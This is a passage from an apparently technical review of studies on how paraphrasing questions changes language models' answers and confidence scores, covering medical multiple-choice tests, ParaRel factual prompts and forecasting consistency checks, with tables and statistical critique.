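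| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence shift | Answers changed | Questions with changed correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29% | 0.42 ± 0.10 | 0.04 | 11% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40% | 0.90 ± 0.16 | 0.07 | 17% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 0.51 ± 0.17 | 0.06 | 13% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% | 0.89 ± 0.15 | 0.07 | 7% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 0.91 ± 0.16 | 0.08 | 15% | 27% |
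| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 0.62 ± 0.23 | 0.06 | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56% | 0.69 ± 0.21 | 0.07 | 12% | 32% |

The last column is higher than the one before it because a question counts if even one of its nine rewordings changes the answer. It would be higher still if changes were spread evenly over the questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the answer-change rate had a standard deviation of 0.24 across questions. If every rewording had the same 12% chance of changing the answer, the standard deviation would be about 0.11. The changes were therefore concentrated in a minority of questions.

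Confidence also predicted accuracy poorly. Mistral 7B had a mean confidence of 0.91 on MedQA but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. Across all the models, the correlation between mean confidence over the rewordings and accuracy was 0.41 on DiagnosisQA and 0.18 on MedQA.

### Answers and confidence can change separately

Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B had the same average confidence shift on MedQA, 0.07, but the 3B model changed its answer more than twice as often. When Alkaeed and colleagues plotted confidence shifts against answer changes for all sixteen models, they found almost no trend on DiagnosisQA and a modest positive one on MedQA. A developer who measured only confidence shifts would learn little about which of these models gives the most consistent answers.

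A model's answer changes when another option overtakes the leading one, which can happen with almost no shift in confidence if the two are nearly level. A large shift can also leave the answer unchanged, as when the model's confidence in A drops from 0.95 to 0.70. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about chest X-ray questions and recommends reporting answer changes together with changes in the margin between yes and no.

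A model's confidence may change before its answer does. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents from French questions in two stages. One question asked for 30,000 divided by 10 and again by 10. After the lighter edit, Qwen3-14B still chose the correct answer, 300, but the probability it gave that answer had already changed. After the heavier edit, it switched to a wrong option. These edits are spelling changes rather than paraphrases, but the same thing could happen with paraphrases.

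The weak relationship that Alkaeed and colleagues report is between averages for whole models. They don't test whether, within one model, the questions with large confidence shifts also have unstable answers. A developer would need that comparison to decide which answers to send for human review.

On DiagnosisQA, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B both had a mean confidence shift of 0.05, but the standard deviation was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Llama's confidence therefore moved by a similar small amount on most questions, while Qwen's must have moved very little on many and a lot on a few. Saturation is a likely reason, because Qwen's mean confidence was 0.95, and a score at that level can rise by at most 0.05 but can fall much further.

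### Which rewordings changed the most answers

Recasting the question was consistently among the rewordings that changed the most answers on both datasets. Replacing clinical terms with lay ones had a similar effect, particularly on MedQA. Expanding or introducing abbreviations and switching between active and passive voice generally changed fewer answers.

The high rate for lay terms has two possible explanations. The models may have learned medicine mostly from text that uses clinical terms, which would make "heart attack" a weaker cue than "myocardial infarction". Or the lay versions may have lost some precision that the filter didn't detect, as with the "collapsed lung" pairs in *PSF-Med*. In that case, the models would be right to respond to the lost detail. Telling the two explanations apart would require several clinicians to review the rewordings that changed answers, without knowing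 that the answers had changed.

### Why the smallest models look steadiest

Qwen2.5 1.5B and its medical version had the smallest confidence shifts in the study, at 0.04 on both datasets. This does not show that small models have more dependable confidence, because the two models' scores were low and close together, with means of 0.41 to 0.46 and standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.13. A shift of 0.04 is large relative to that spread. On MedQA, it equals 40% of the standard deviation of Qwen2.5 1.5B's confidence, while Llama 3.1 8B's shift of 0.06 equals only 26% of its standard deviation. On DiagnosisQA, the ratios are similar, at 31% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 33% for Llama 3.1 8B. These ratios are approximate because the published shifts are rounded to two decimals.

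The study's definition of confidence, the highest probability given to any option, also favours models that spread their probability across several options. Suppose a rewording moves option A from 0.42 to 0.35 and option B from 0.36 to 0.43. A has lost 0.07, but the highest probability has moved only from 0.42 to 0.43, so the measured shift is 0.01. A model that starts with 0.90 on one option has no second option close enough to keep the score up when the first one falls.

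A third possibility is that the smallest models use less of the information in the question, so its wording affects them less. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 29% of the MedQA questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Low accuracy also makes these models look more stable on worst-case instability, which doesn't count switches from one wrong answer to another. Qwen2.5 1.5B had the lowest worst-case instability of any model on MedQA, at 15%. On DiagnosisQA, where its accuracy was 46%, it rose to 25%, although its answer-change rate was only slightly higher (13% compared with 11%).

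In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) found an even clearer case of stable but wrong answers. The study tested small models on medical questions in five prompt styles, including a formal version, a simplified one and one that told the model to act as a doctor. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, was both the most consistent and the least accurate of the four instruction-tuned models. It gave the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of 200 MedQA questions.

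### Medical training made no reliable difference

Alkaeed and colleagues tested whether further training on medical text helps a model recognise that two descriptions of a case are equivalent. They compared seven pairs of general and medical models, each pair from the same family and of similar size. Across two datasets, this gave fourteen comparisons of how often the models changed their answers after rewording, and only one difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). In that comparison, the medical version of Qwen2.5 7B changed its answers to MedQA questions 5.2 percentage points more often than the original did (p = 0.02). One such result in fourteen tests is unsurprising even if medical training has no effect.

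Medical training may still have a small effect. The medical model changed its answer more often in six of the seven MedQA pairs. The average difference across all seven was 2.5 points, which is too small to detect with 100 questions. One pair also provides little evidence, because Qwen2.5 3B and its medical version had identical accuracy and mean confidence on both datasets. The medical version's extra training may have been too light to matter.

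Medical training affected confidence shifts more often, but in no consistent direction. Six of the fourteen comparisons were statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The medical model had the smaller shift in three of these, all from the Qwen family, and the larger shift in the other three, all from the Llama family. The biggest difference was 0.019.

Another audit of medical models, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), also found no general advantage for specialised training. Two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, changed their answers less often than any of the medical models it tested. Some of the audit's edits removed facts from the question, so these results don't measure the effect of rewording alone.

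### The effect of 4-bit quantization

To save memory, the researchers stored each model parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 in the main experiment. This compression, called quantization, introduces small errors that could make a model less stable. They repeated the test at 16 bits on the eight models that had 7 or 8 billion parameters and formed matched pairs.

Quantization hardly affected the confidence shift, which changed by between −0.01 and +0.02. The answer-change rate rose from roughly 10% to 12% on average. Some models were affected more. Llama 3.1 8B changed 3% of its answers on DiagnosisQA at 16 bits and 7% at 4 bits, and the share of questions on which its correctness changed rose from 12% to 20%. For Qwen2.5 7B on MedQA, that share fell from 25% to 18%. Quantization therefore doesn't explain most of the instability, but it can change how two models compare.

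### No large or frontier models

The largest models in the study have 8 billion parameters, and every model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The results may not hold for frontier models or for models that reason before answering.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on larger models in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 512 MedQA cases in a less formal style. A clinician checked 51 of the rewrites and judged them all equivalent to the originals. Nine models then proposed a diagnosis for each case without seeing answer options. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and some others were about as accurate on the rewritten cases as on the originals.

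That is encouraging, but Cai and colleagues measured only accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four models that answer questions about pathology images, yet 8% to 23% of the answers changed. Cai and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether DeepSeek-R1's individual answers changed or how far its confidence moved.

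## Stated and sampled confidence on reworded factual prompts

The medical questions were multiple choice, so researchers could read confidence from the option letters. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no options. Matta and colleagues compared verbalized confidence, P(True) and sampled confidence on open factual prompts, and found that the steadiest scores were the least informative.

### 1,500 facts in two wordings

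The prompts come from ParaRel. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced this collection to test whether models complete equivalent sentences in the same way. For example, a model should complete both "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" with "Showtime". ParaRel contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, including birthplaces and manufacturers.

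Matta and colleagues sampled 1,500 facts, each worded with two patterns, and gave them to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. The model wrote 16 replies to each wording, choosing tokens partly at random, and a language model grouped the replies by meaning. The researchers computed the three scores and kept the highest that any reply to a wording received. The confidence shift for a fact is the absolute difference between the highest scores for its two wordings.

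Sampled confidence shifted by 0.163 on average. The researchers give a single figure, 0.025, for the other two methods, verbalized confidence and P(True). The same sentence gives a result of 0.060 on another test, but P(True) is elsewhere reported to have scored 0.268 on that test, so both figures probably describe only verbalized confidence. The researchers describe P(True) as similarly steady under rewording.

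ParaRel's wordings are close in meaning but not always strictly equivalent. Elazar and colleagues call them "quasi-paraphrases", and the graduate students they had check 156 pairs accepted 95.5%. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found other flaws in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*. Some facts appear twice with different answers. For example, both Sony and Nintendo are listed as the maker of the SNES-CD. Some patterns produce unnatural sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". The listed birthplaces include both Glasgow and Scotland, which can both be true of one person. If a model's replies alternate between the two and the grouping step treats them as different answers, its sampled confidence falls even though it isn't uncertain about the birthplace.

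### Why equivalent questions should receive equal scores

Matta and colleagues imagine all the ways the world might be, given what the model does not know. Confidence in an answer is then the total probability of the worlds in which that answer is correct. Homeland premiered on Showtime in exactly the worlds in which it originally aired on Showtime, so the two prompts ask about one event, and one event has one probability. If x and x′ are equivalent wordings and y is an answer, the requirement is:

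confidence(x, y) = confidence(x′, y)

Another argument comes from betting and goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In this argument, the score is the price at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is correct. If the price is $0.90 under one wording and $0.60 under the other, a bettor can buy the ticket from the model for $0.60 and sell it back for $0.90, gaining $0.30 whether or not the answer is correct. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. In a companion paper, *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou trained a model with a penalty for scores that such bets could exploit. Its confidence became more coherent than that of a model trained to improve its Brier score.

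The requirement applies only if the two wordings have the same meaning and the question has one correct answer, and ParaRel doesn't always meet those conditions. The requirement doesn't depend on language models having coherent beliefs, since the researchers wanted to test whether they do.

Sampled confidence also assumes that the share of replies giving an answer equals the model's confidence in it. This can't hold at every level of randomness. Suppose a model gives the one-word answers Showtime and HBO probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5, the setting in this study, squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.69 and 0.31. Sampled confidence in Showtime rises by 0.09 even though the model hasn't changed. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a failed test could mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that sampling doesn't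 reveal them. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) makes a related point, that a model's uncertainty under one wording may differ from its uncertainty about what the question means.

The experiment also tests something weaker than the requirement, because it compares the highest scores under the two wordings even when they belong to different answers. In an example from Hagström and colleagues, a model gives Edinburgh as Anne Redpath's place of death under one wording and London under another. If 90% of the replies gave Edinburgh under the first wording and 90% gave London under the second, the measured shift would be zero.

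### Saturated scores pass the test without being informative

A shift of 0.025 in verbalized confidence is weak evidence of stability, because saturated scores (those close to 1) hardly change under any paraphrase. Keeping only the highest of 16 scores for each wording adds to the saturation. If a model states a confidence of 0.70 in fifteen replies and 1.00 in one, that wording receives a score of 1.00.

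The value of a stable score depends on how well it tracks correctness. Matta and colleagues measured this on 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with unambiguous answers. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.559 and P(True) had 0.596, both only slightly better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Sampled confidence reached 0.825. Calibration error, in the root-mean-square version of ECE, was 0.778 for verbalized confidence, 0.700 for P(True) and 0.251 for sampled confidence. For a model that always states 1.00, this error equals the share of wrong answers, so such a model would get 0.778 if it were right 22% of the time.

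Another test added up the verbalized confidence in all the different answers the model gave to one question. Only one of them can be correct, so the total should be 1. The total differed from 1 by 5.055 on average, as would happen if a model gave about six incompatible answers and was nearly certain of each.

Confidence scores can also stay near 0. In a smaller run, Llama 3.2 3B got no SimpleQA questions right and had a calibration error for verbalized confidence of 0.000, so its scores must have been 0 or very close to it throughout. Despite their perfect calibration, the scores were useless for choosing between answers because they barely varied.

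Small models often state confidence near the top of the scale, a pattern called saturation. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the scores were 95 or higher, and the AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. The models did seem to have some relevant information, because their average confidence was lower on questions that more of them got wrong (a correlation of 0.50), but the score for any single question reflected very little of it. Replacing the number with ten verbal categories didn't help, and five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly.

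Saturation also affects larger models. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), Qwen3-30B stated a confidence of 100 in 55.8% of cases.

Stated confidence can still be informative. When Meyer and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence score together, the stated scores had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement with three extra samples had lower AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are based on only nine wrong answers for DeepSeek Flash and eight for Claude Sonnet 5, and three samples give a coarse score, but the results are a reason not to assume that the ranking from Qwen-30B applies to every model.

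Sampled confidence can also reach its maximum on wrong answers, because a model may repeat the same mistake. All three extra samples matched the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 48% of a frontier model's answers with at least 80% agreement among samples were wrong. A paraphrase test would give that model a high score for its consistency.

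*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) drew ten sets of paraphrases of factual statements and found that P(True) separated true statements from false ones about equally well in each set. This result concerns the overall ranking of statements, not the stability of individual scores.

### How much of the 0.163 is chance

Part of the 0.163 must come from the chance variation between batches of replies. Suppose each reply has a probability p of agreeing with the main answer, and each batch has n replies. The difference between the two shares then has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n). The average absolute value of a bell-shaped variable centred on zero is about 0.80 times its standard deviation, so with 16 replies:

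- At p = 0.5, the expected gap is 0.80 × √(0.5/16) = 0.80 × 0.177, or about 0.14.
- At p = 0.9, it is 0.80 × √(0.18/16) = 0.80 × 0.106, or about 0.085.

The bell curve is only an approximation for 16 replies. Calculating the exact probabilities gives these results:

| True agreement rate | Expected gap between two batches of 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.140 |
| 0.70 | 0.128 |
| 0.90 | 0.081 |
| 0.99 | 0.017 |

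The published shift of 0.163 is higher than all of these, but not by much if the model was often unsure. The share due to chance depends on how many facts the model was unsure about.

Comparing only the highest share in each batch can hide some of the change between batches. If a model is split evenly between two answers, nine of the 16 replies in one batch might give the first answer, while nine of the 16 in the other batch give the second. The first answer's share has changed from 9/16 to 7/16, but the highest share is 9/16 both times. In this case the gap expected from chance falls from 0.140 to 0.084. If the model instead gives one answer half the time and scatters the rest over many others, the same answer nearly always has the highest share, and the expected gap stays close to 0.14. Missing replies widen the expected gap. The researchers excluded refusals and cut-off replies, and with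 only eight usable replies per wording, the gap at p = 0.5 would be 0.196.

If the effects of chance and wording are independent and roughly bell-shaped, their squares add. A chance component of 0.14 would then leave √(0.163² − 0.14²), or about 0.08, for the wording, and a chance component of 0.08 would leave about 0.14. So the wording probably did change sampled confidence, by between half of the published 0.163 and nearly all of it.

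Matta and colleagues explain the 0.163 in two different ways. They first attribute it to sampling each wording independently, which suggests noise. Later they argue that the instability is not noise, because it grew when they used more samples. Across six other models, the spread of scores between wordings rose from 0.438 with 4 replies to 0.508 with 16, whereas a spread caused only by noise would have roughly halved.

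This is good evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. But the increase itself may come from the way the score works. If a model gives a different answer every time under one wording, its most common answer has a share of 1/4 with 4 replies and 1/16 with 16. If it always gives the same answer under another wording, that share is 1. The spread therefore grows from 0.75 to 0.94 although the model has not changed. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) analyses this kind of bias for questions with two possible replies and finds that it is largest when the model is evenly split. Such a model should score 0.50, but on average it would score 0.69 with 4 replies and 0.60 with 16.

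The study lacks a repeat baseline. The researchers could have drawn a second batch of 16 replies to the first wording and calculated the gap between the two batches, using the same grouping step and exclusions. The effect of rewording would then be the gap between wordings minus the gap between repeats. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends measuring this kind of noise directly, by drawing new answers to the same question, and *Compared to What?* includes repeated sampling of unchanged prompts as one of its checks.

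*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) shows how much difference the control can make. The study compared the text of 42 models' replies to 30 open-ended prompts and their paraphrases. Average similarity was 0.781 among replies to a prompt and its paraphrases, and 0.821 among replies to the same prompt. Paraphrasing therefore accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.219 shortfall from perfect similarity. The study measured text similarity rather than confidence, so the proportion may not carry over to Qwen's 0.163.

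### Nine more models

Matta and colleagues repeated the tests on nine other models with fewer questions. The ParaRel part covered 35 facts in about six wordings each. The table shows the average spread of scores for a fact, which appears to be the highest score minus the lowest.

| Model | Spread of sampled confidence | Spread of verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.252 | 0.207 |
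| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.280 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.498 | 0.314 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.625 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.677 | 0.123 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.541 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.522 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 0.323 | 0.311 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.584 | 0.287 |

These spreads cover about six wordings instead of two, so they are not comparable with the 0.163. For bell-shaped scores, the largest gap among six is about 2.2 times the average gap between two, so a shift of 0.163 would correspond to a spread of roughly 0.37. Most of the nine models had larger spreads than that. Chance also produces larger spreads with six wordings, about 0.32 at an agreement rate of 0.5 and 0.19 at 0.9. Chance alone could therefore explain the spreads of the two smallest Llama models and perhaps the DeepSeek model, but it is unlikely to explain spreads of 0.5 or more.

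Verbalized confidence was much less steady here than the 0.025 for Qwen-30B suggests. Its spread was above 0.5 in two of the Llama models, and the lowest value, for Gemma 3n E4B, was 0.123. Saturation can hide sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't in every model.

The paper is inconsistent about how model size affects sensitivity to wording. One passage describes smaller models as more sensitive, while the discussion section describes sensitivity as growing with size in the Llama family. The data support the second statement, since the spread of sampled confidence rises from 0.252 in the smallest Llama model to 0.625 in the largest. In the Gemma family, the spread falls with size, from 0.677 to 0.541. The test used 35 facts, and the Llama models come from three different releases, so neither trend is strong evidence about the effect of size.

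The small Llama models may look steady because their replies are so varied. On a measure of shared word sequences, the 3-billion-parameter model's replies to the same prompt varied 40% more than the 70-billion-parameter model's. If a model's answers vary widely under every wording, its sampled confidence saturates at the bottom of the scale and has little room to change. A larger model that knows a fact but recalls it under only some wordings would have sampled confidence that varies widely across wordings.

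Older results on the answers themselves show that larger models are slightly more consistent. On a cleaned version of ParaRel, Hagström and colleagues found that the first LLaMA models gave the same answer to both wordings in 67% of pairs at 7 billion parameters and 71% at 65 billion. They made the models choose from a fixed list of answers, so scattered replies couldn't affect the result in the same way.

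### RLHF and step-by-step reasoning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce replies that people prefer. To see its effect, Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with a Nemotron version that had received additional RLHF. The calibration error of sampled confidence fell from 0.365 to 0.325, meaning the confidence scores were closer to accuracy on average. However, their AUROC dropped from 0.591 to 0.498, so they separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

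Those changes concern calibration and discrimination, so they don't show whether RLHF makes confidence more sensitive to paraphrase. The comparison may also be confounded, because the starting values of 0.365 and 0.591 are identical to those in the paper's results table for Llama 3.3 70B, a later release. If that was the model used, the difference includes the change of release as well as the extra training.

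Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts for Llama 3 8B hardly changed the spread between ParaRel wordings, which fell from 0.498 to 0.488. Calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212. On questions that combine two facts, the gap between the model's confidence in the whole question and the value implied by its confidence in the two parts shrank from 0.244 to 0.144.

As in the experiment by Xia and colleagues, short factual prompts may leave little for reasoning to improve. An instruction added to an 8-billion-parameter model is also a weak substitute for a model trained to reason. Three models in the table can reason before they answer: the distilled DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Their spreads of sampled confidence were 0.323, 0.522 and 0.584, which were not consistently lower than those of the other models. The paper lists Qwen3 and Gemini as ordinary instruction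 models and doesn't report whether their reasoning was switched on. None of the three has a counterpart in the table that differs only in reasoning training, so the DeepSeek model's low spread could equally come from its size or its original training data.

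## Rewording questions about future events

In the experiments on medical and factual questions, confidence was a number attached to an answer, but when someone asks a model how likely an event is, the probability is the answer. No separate answer can change while the score stays the same, which removes one difficulty in measuring a confidence shift. Forecasts also have more room to rise or fall than saturated scores on trivia, since the probability of an uncertain event should be well away from 0 and 1.

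Rewording a question can test a model's forecast before the outcome is known. If the model gives an event in 2035 a probability of 0.30 under one wording and 0.60 under another with the same meaning, the two forecasts can't both be right. This test can't determine which forecast is wrong, and a model that answered 0.50 to every question would pass it.

### Four wordings of each question

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this idea to find errors in answers that people can't easily verify. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Newer models replaced both long ago, so the results are out of date, but the study includes a repeat baseline, which most later work lacks.

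The researchers took 104 questions from Autocast, a collection of forecasting questions, had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each, and removed invalid paraphrases by hand. One question asks whether the Cavendish variety's share of global banana exports will "fall below 50% by 2035". One of its paraphrases is "Before 2035, will the Cavendish's contribution to worldwide banana exports drop under 50%?" The researchers prompted the model to reason about each question before giving a probability. They asked each question three times at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, and kept the median forecast. A question's score was the largest gap between the forecasts for any two of its four wordings.

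These gaps averaged 0.21 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.13 for GPT-4. They exceeded 0.2 on 32 questions (30.8%) for GPT-3.5-turbo and 13 (12.5%) for GPT-4. Because each is the largest gap for its question, they overstate the typical difference between two wordings. If the forecasts for a question are roughly bell-shaped, two randomly chosen wordings would differ by about 0.12 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.07 for GPT-4.

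Some gaps may come from flawed paraphrases. One question is whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050, but one of its paraphrases uses the word "casualties", which often includes the wounded. A higher forecast for that version would be correct. Because the score is the largest gap, one loose paraphrase can raise it.

As a baseline, Fluri and colleagues replaced the four wordings of each question with four exact repeats of it. With the repeats, gaps above 0.2 occurred on 6% of the questions instead of about 30%, so randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large gaps. They show this baseline only for GPT-3.5-turbo. If GPT-4 varied as much between repeats, randomness would account for about half of its large gaps, but GPT-4 may well have varied less. Each forecast was the median of three replies, which removes some of the random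 variation that a user who asks once would see.

### Asking for a standard paraphrase first

To make forecasts depend less on wording, the researchers told the models to write a short, standard version of each question and base their forecast on that version. If all four wordings led to the same standard version, the model would be answering the same question each time.

They also tried a prompt aimed at a different inconsistency, in which the model had to write the opposite question and make the two probabilities add up to 1. The table shows how both prompts affected the gaps between paraphrases at a temperature of 0.

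| Model | Prompt | Mean largest gap | Gaps above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Original | 0.21 | 30.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Standard paraphrase first | 0.26 | 37.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Opposite question first | 0.28 | 41.3% |
| GPT-4 | Original | 0.13 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | Standard paraphrase first | 0.13 | 14.4% |
| GPT-4 | Opposite question first | 0.17 | 17.3% |

Asking the models for a standard paraphrase didn't help. GPT-4's increase from 12.5% to 14.4% is a difference of only two questions and is best treated as no change. The models didn't always reduce the four wordings to the same standard version, and the researchers suspect that the extra instructions also confused the models. They report that they failed to find the right prompt, but don't claim that none exists.

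The opposite-question prompt reduced the inconsistency it targeted, between a question and its negation. For GPT-4, the share of pairs with large inconsistencies of this kind fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but answers to paraphrased questions became slightly less consistent.

### Measuring disagreement as a guaranteed profit

Subtracting one probability from the other gives the same result for a move from 0.50 to 0.55 as for a move from 0.94 to 0.99, although the second cuts the chance that the event won't happen from 6% to 1%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a score that accounts for this. The score builds on the Dutch book argument, in which a bettor profits from a model that sets two different prices for bets on the same event.

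If the model traded without limit at fixed prices, any disagreement would allow an infinite profit. The researchers therefore assume that prices move as the bettor trades. Moving the price of an event from p₀ to p earns log p − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

For a forecast a that an event will happen and a forecast n that it won't, the paper gives this formula:

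score = −2 log(√(a(1 − n)) + √((1 − a)n))

The formula for paraphrases follows from one substitution. If the model gives the paraphrase a probability of b, it implies a probability of 1 − b that the event won't happen. Replacing n with 1 − b gives:

score = −2 log(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

The paper's appendix reaches the same result directly. A bettor who moves both prices to p earns 2 log p − log(ab) if the event happens and 2 log(1 − p) − log((1 − a)(1 − b)) if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is highest when these two amounts are equal, which requires:

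p = √(ab) / (√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

Putting this p into either expression gives the formula above. In the appendix's example, the forecasts are 0.70 and 0.40, so the two square roots are √0.28 = 0.529 and √0.18 = 0.424, which add up to 0.953. The score is −2 log 0.953, or about 0.095, and the best price is 0.529 / 0.953 = 0.555, both of which match the appendix.

A pair of forecasts fails the test if its score is 0.01 or more. The researchers chose this threshold to correspond to forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60.

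| Forecasts | Gap | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 | Just fails |
| 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.003 | Passes |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.009 | Just passes |
| 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.016 | Fails |

Near the middle of the scale, the score grows with the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the score to about a quarter. Near the ends, a much smaller gap is enough to cause a failure.

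A second score in the paper divides the gap by √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001) and fails any pair above 0.129. This threshold is meant to allow as much variation as would be expected from a forecaster that estimated each probability by simulating the world 400 times. The two scores usually agree, but the pair 0.90 and 0.95 passes the first and fails the second, with a score of 0.134. The figure of 400 is an assumption about how much noise is acceptable, not a measurement of how much any model's forecasts vary.

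### o1-mini failed on more than half of the pairs

Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. All concerned events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. Each question had a title and a paragraph of criteria for deciding the outcome. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and another model call filtered out pairs that didn't match. This left 200 pairs from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news.

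OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed on 56% of the pairs from the forecasting sites and 53% of those from the news. On the second score, it failed on 61% and 56%, respectively. Its average profit-based scores were 0.07 for the forecasting sites and 0.06 for the news. A pair of forecasts of 0.37 and 0.63 would score 0.07, but the forecasts in a typical pair were probably closer together, because a few extreme disagreements can raise the average considerably.

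These failure rates can't be compared with the 12.5% for GPT-4 in the 2023 study, because the failure threshold here is far stricter. Forecasts of 0.40 and 0.60 are right at the 2023 study's limit for a large gap, but they score 0.041 here, four times the threshold.

In the newer study, o1-mini looks unusually unsteady. GPT-4o-mini, an instruction model, failed on 27% of the news-based pairs, with an average score of 0.013. On a separate set of questions about events up to 2028, GPT-4o failed on 37% when prompted to reason first. Reasoning models were about as steady as instruction models on short factual questions, but forecasting requires more judgment. o1-mini may have reached different conclusions because the same evidence can get different weight each time a model produces a long chain of reasoning.

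The study does not report how much forecasts change when the same question is repeated, so some of the 56% and 53% could have occurred without any rewording. The researchers acknowledge that forecasts vary between runs and leave measuring that variation to future work. GPT-4o-mini read each of o1-mini's replies and extracted the probability, which may also have added errors.

### Consistent forecasters were not reliably more accurate

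If more consistent models also forecast better, a paraphrase test could indicate how accurate a model is without years of waiting for outcomes. To check whether they do, the researchers compared each forecaster's average inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

For paraphrases, the correlation was 0.57 on questions from the forecasting sites but only 0.13 on news-based questions. On the second score, it was 0.61 and 0.24. The correlations were much higher for a test of conditional probabilities, at 0.92 and 0.71. That test multiplies the probability of one event by the probability of a second event given the first, then compares the result with the forecast that both will happen. To pass it, a model must relate several forecasts to each other, whereas the paraphrase test only requires it to recognise the same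 question twice.

Some of the correlation between paraphrase consistency and forecasting accuracy may reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The error rate on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, had a correlation of 0.55 with the Brier score on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news-based ones. Paraphrase consistency predicted accuracy about as well as MMLU error did on the forecasting-site questions, but less well on the news-based ones.

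The comparison included at most 15 forecasters, some of them the same model with and without written reasoning. With 15 independent forecasters, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.6 for a correlation of 0.13, and from about 0.1 to 0.8 for a correlation of 0.57, so the difference between the two sources could be due to chance. Like the averages in the medical study, these correlations compare whole models, so they don't show whether a large gap on one question signals a poor forecast.

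### Forcing the wordings to agree

The best price p in the profit calculation is also a compromise between the two forecasts. Its log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are the average of the two forecasts' log odds. For forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60, the compromise is 0.55. The researchers built a forecaster that paraphrases each question, gets a forecast for both wordings and reports the compromise.

One round of the procedure doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the original question gets a probability of 0.50, its paraphrase 0.60, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.70. The procedure reports about 0.55 for the original and 0.65 for the first paraphrase, because it compares each question with its own paraphrase. Repeating the procedure brings the two results closer together.

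The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on news-based questions. The last column comes from a parallel experiment that reconciled each question with its negation instead of a paraphrase.

| Rounds | Paraphrase pairs that failed | Brier score | Brier score when reconciling negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.176 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.175 | 0.202 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.174 | 0.201 |
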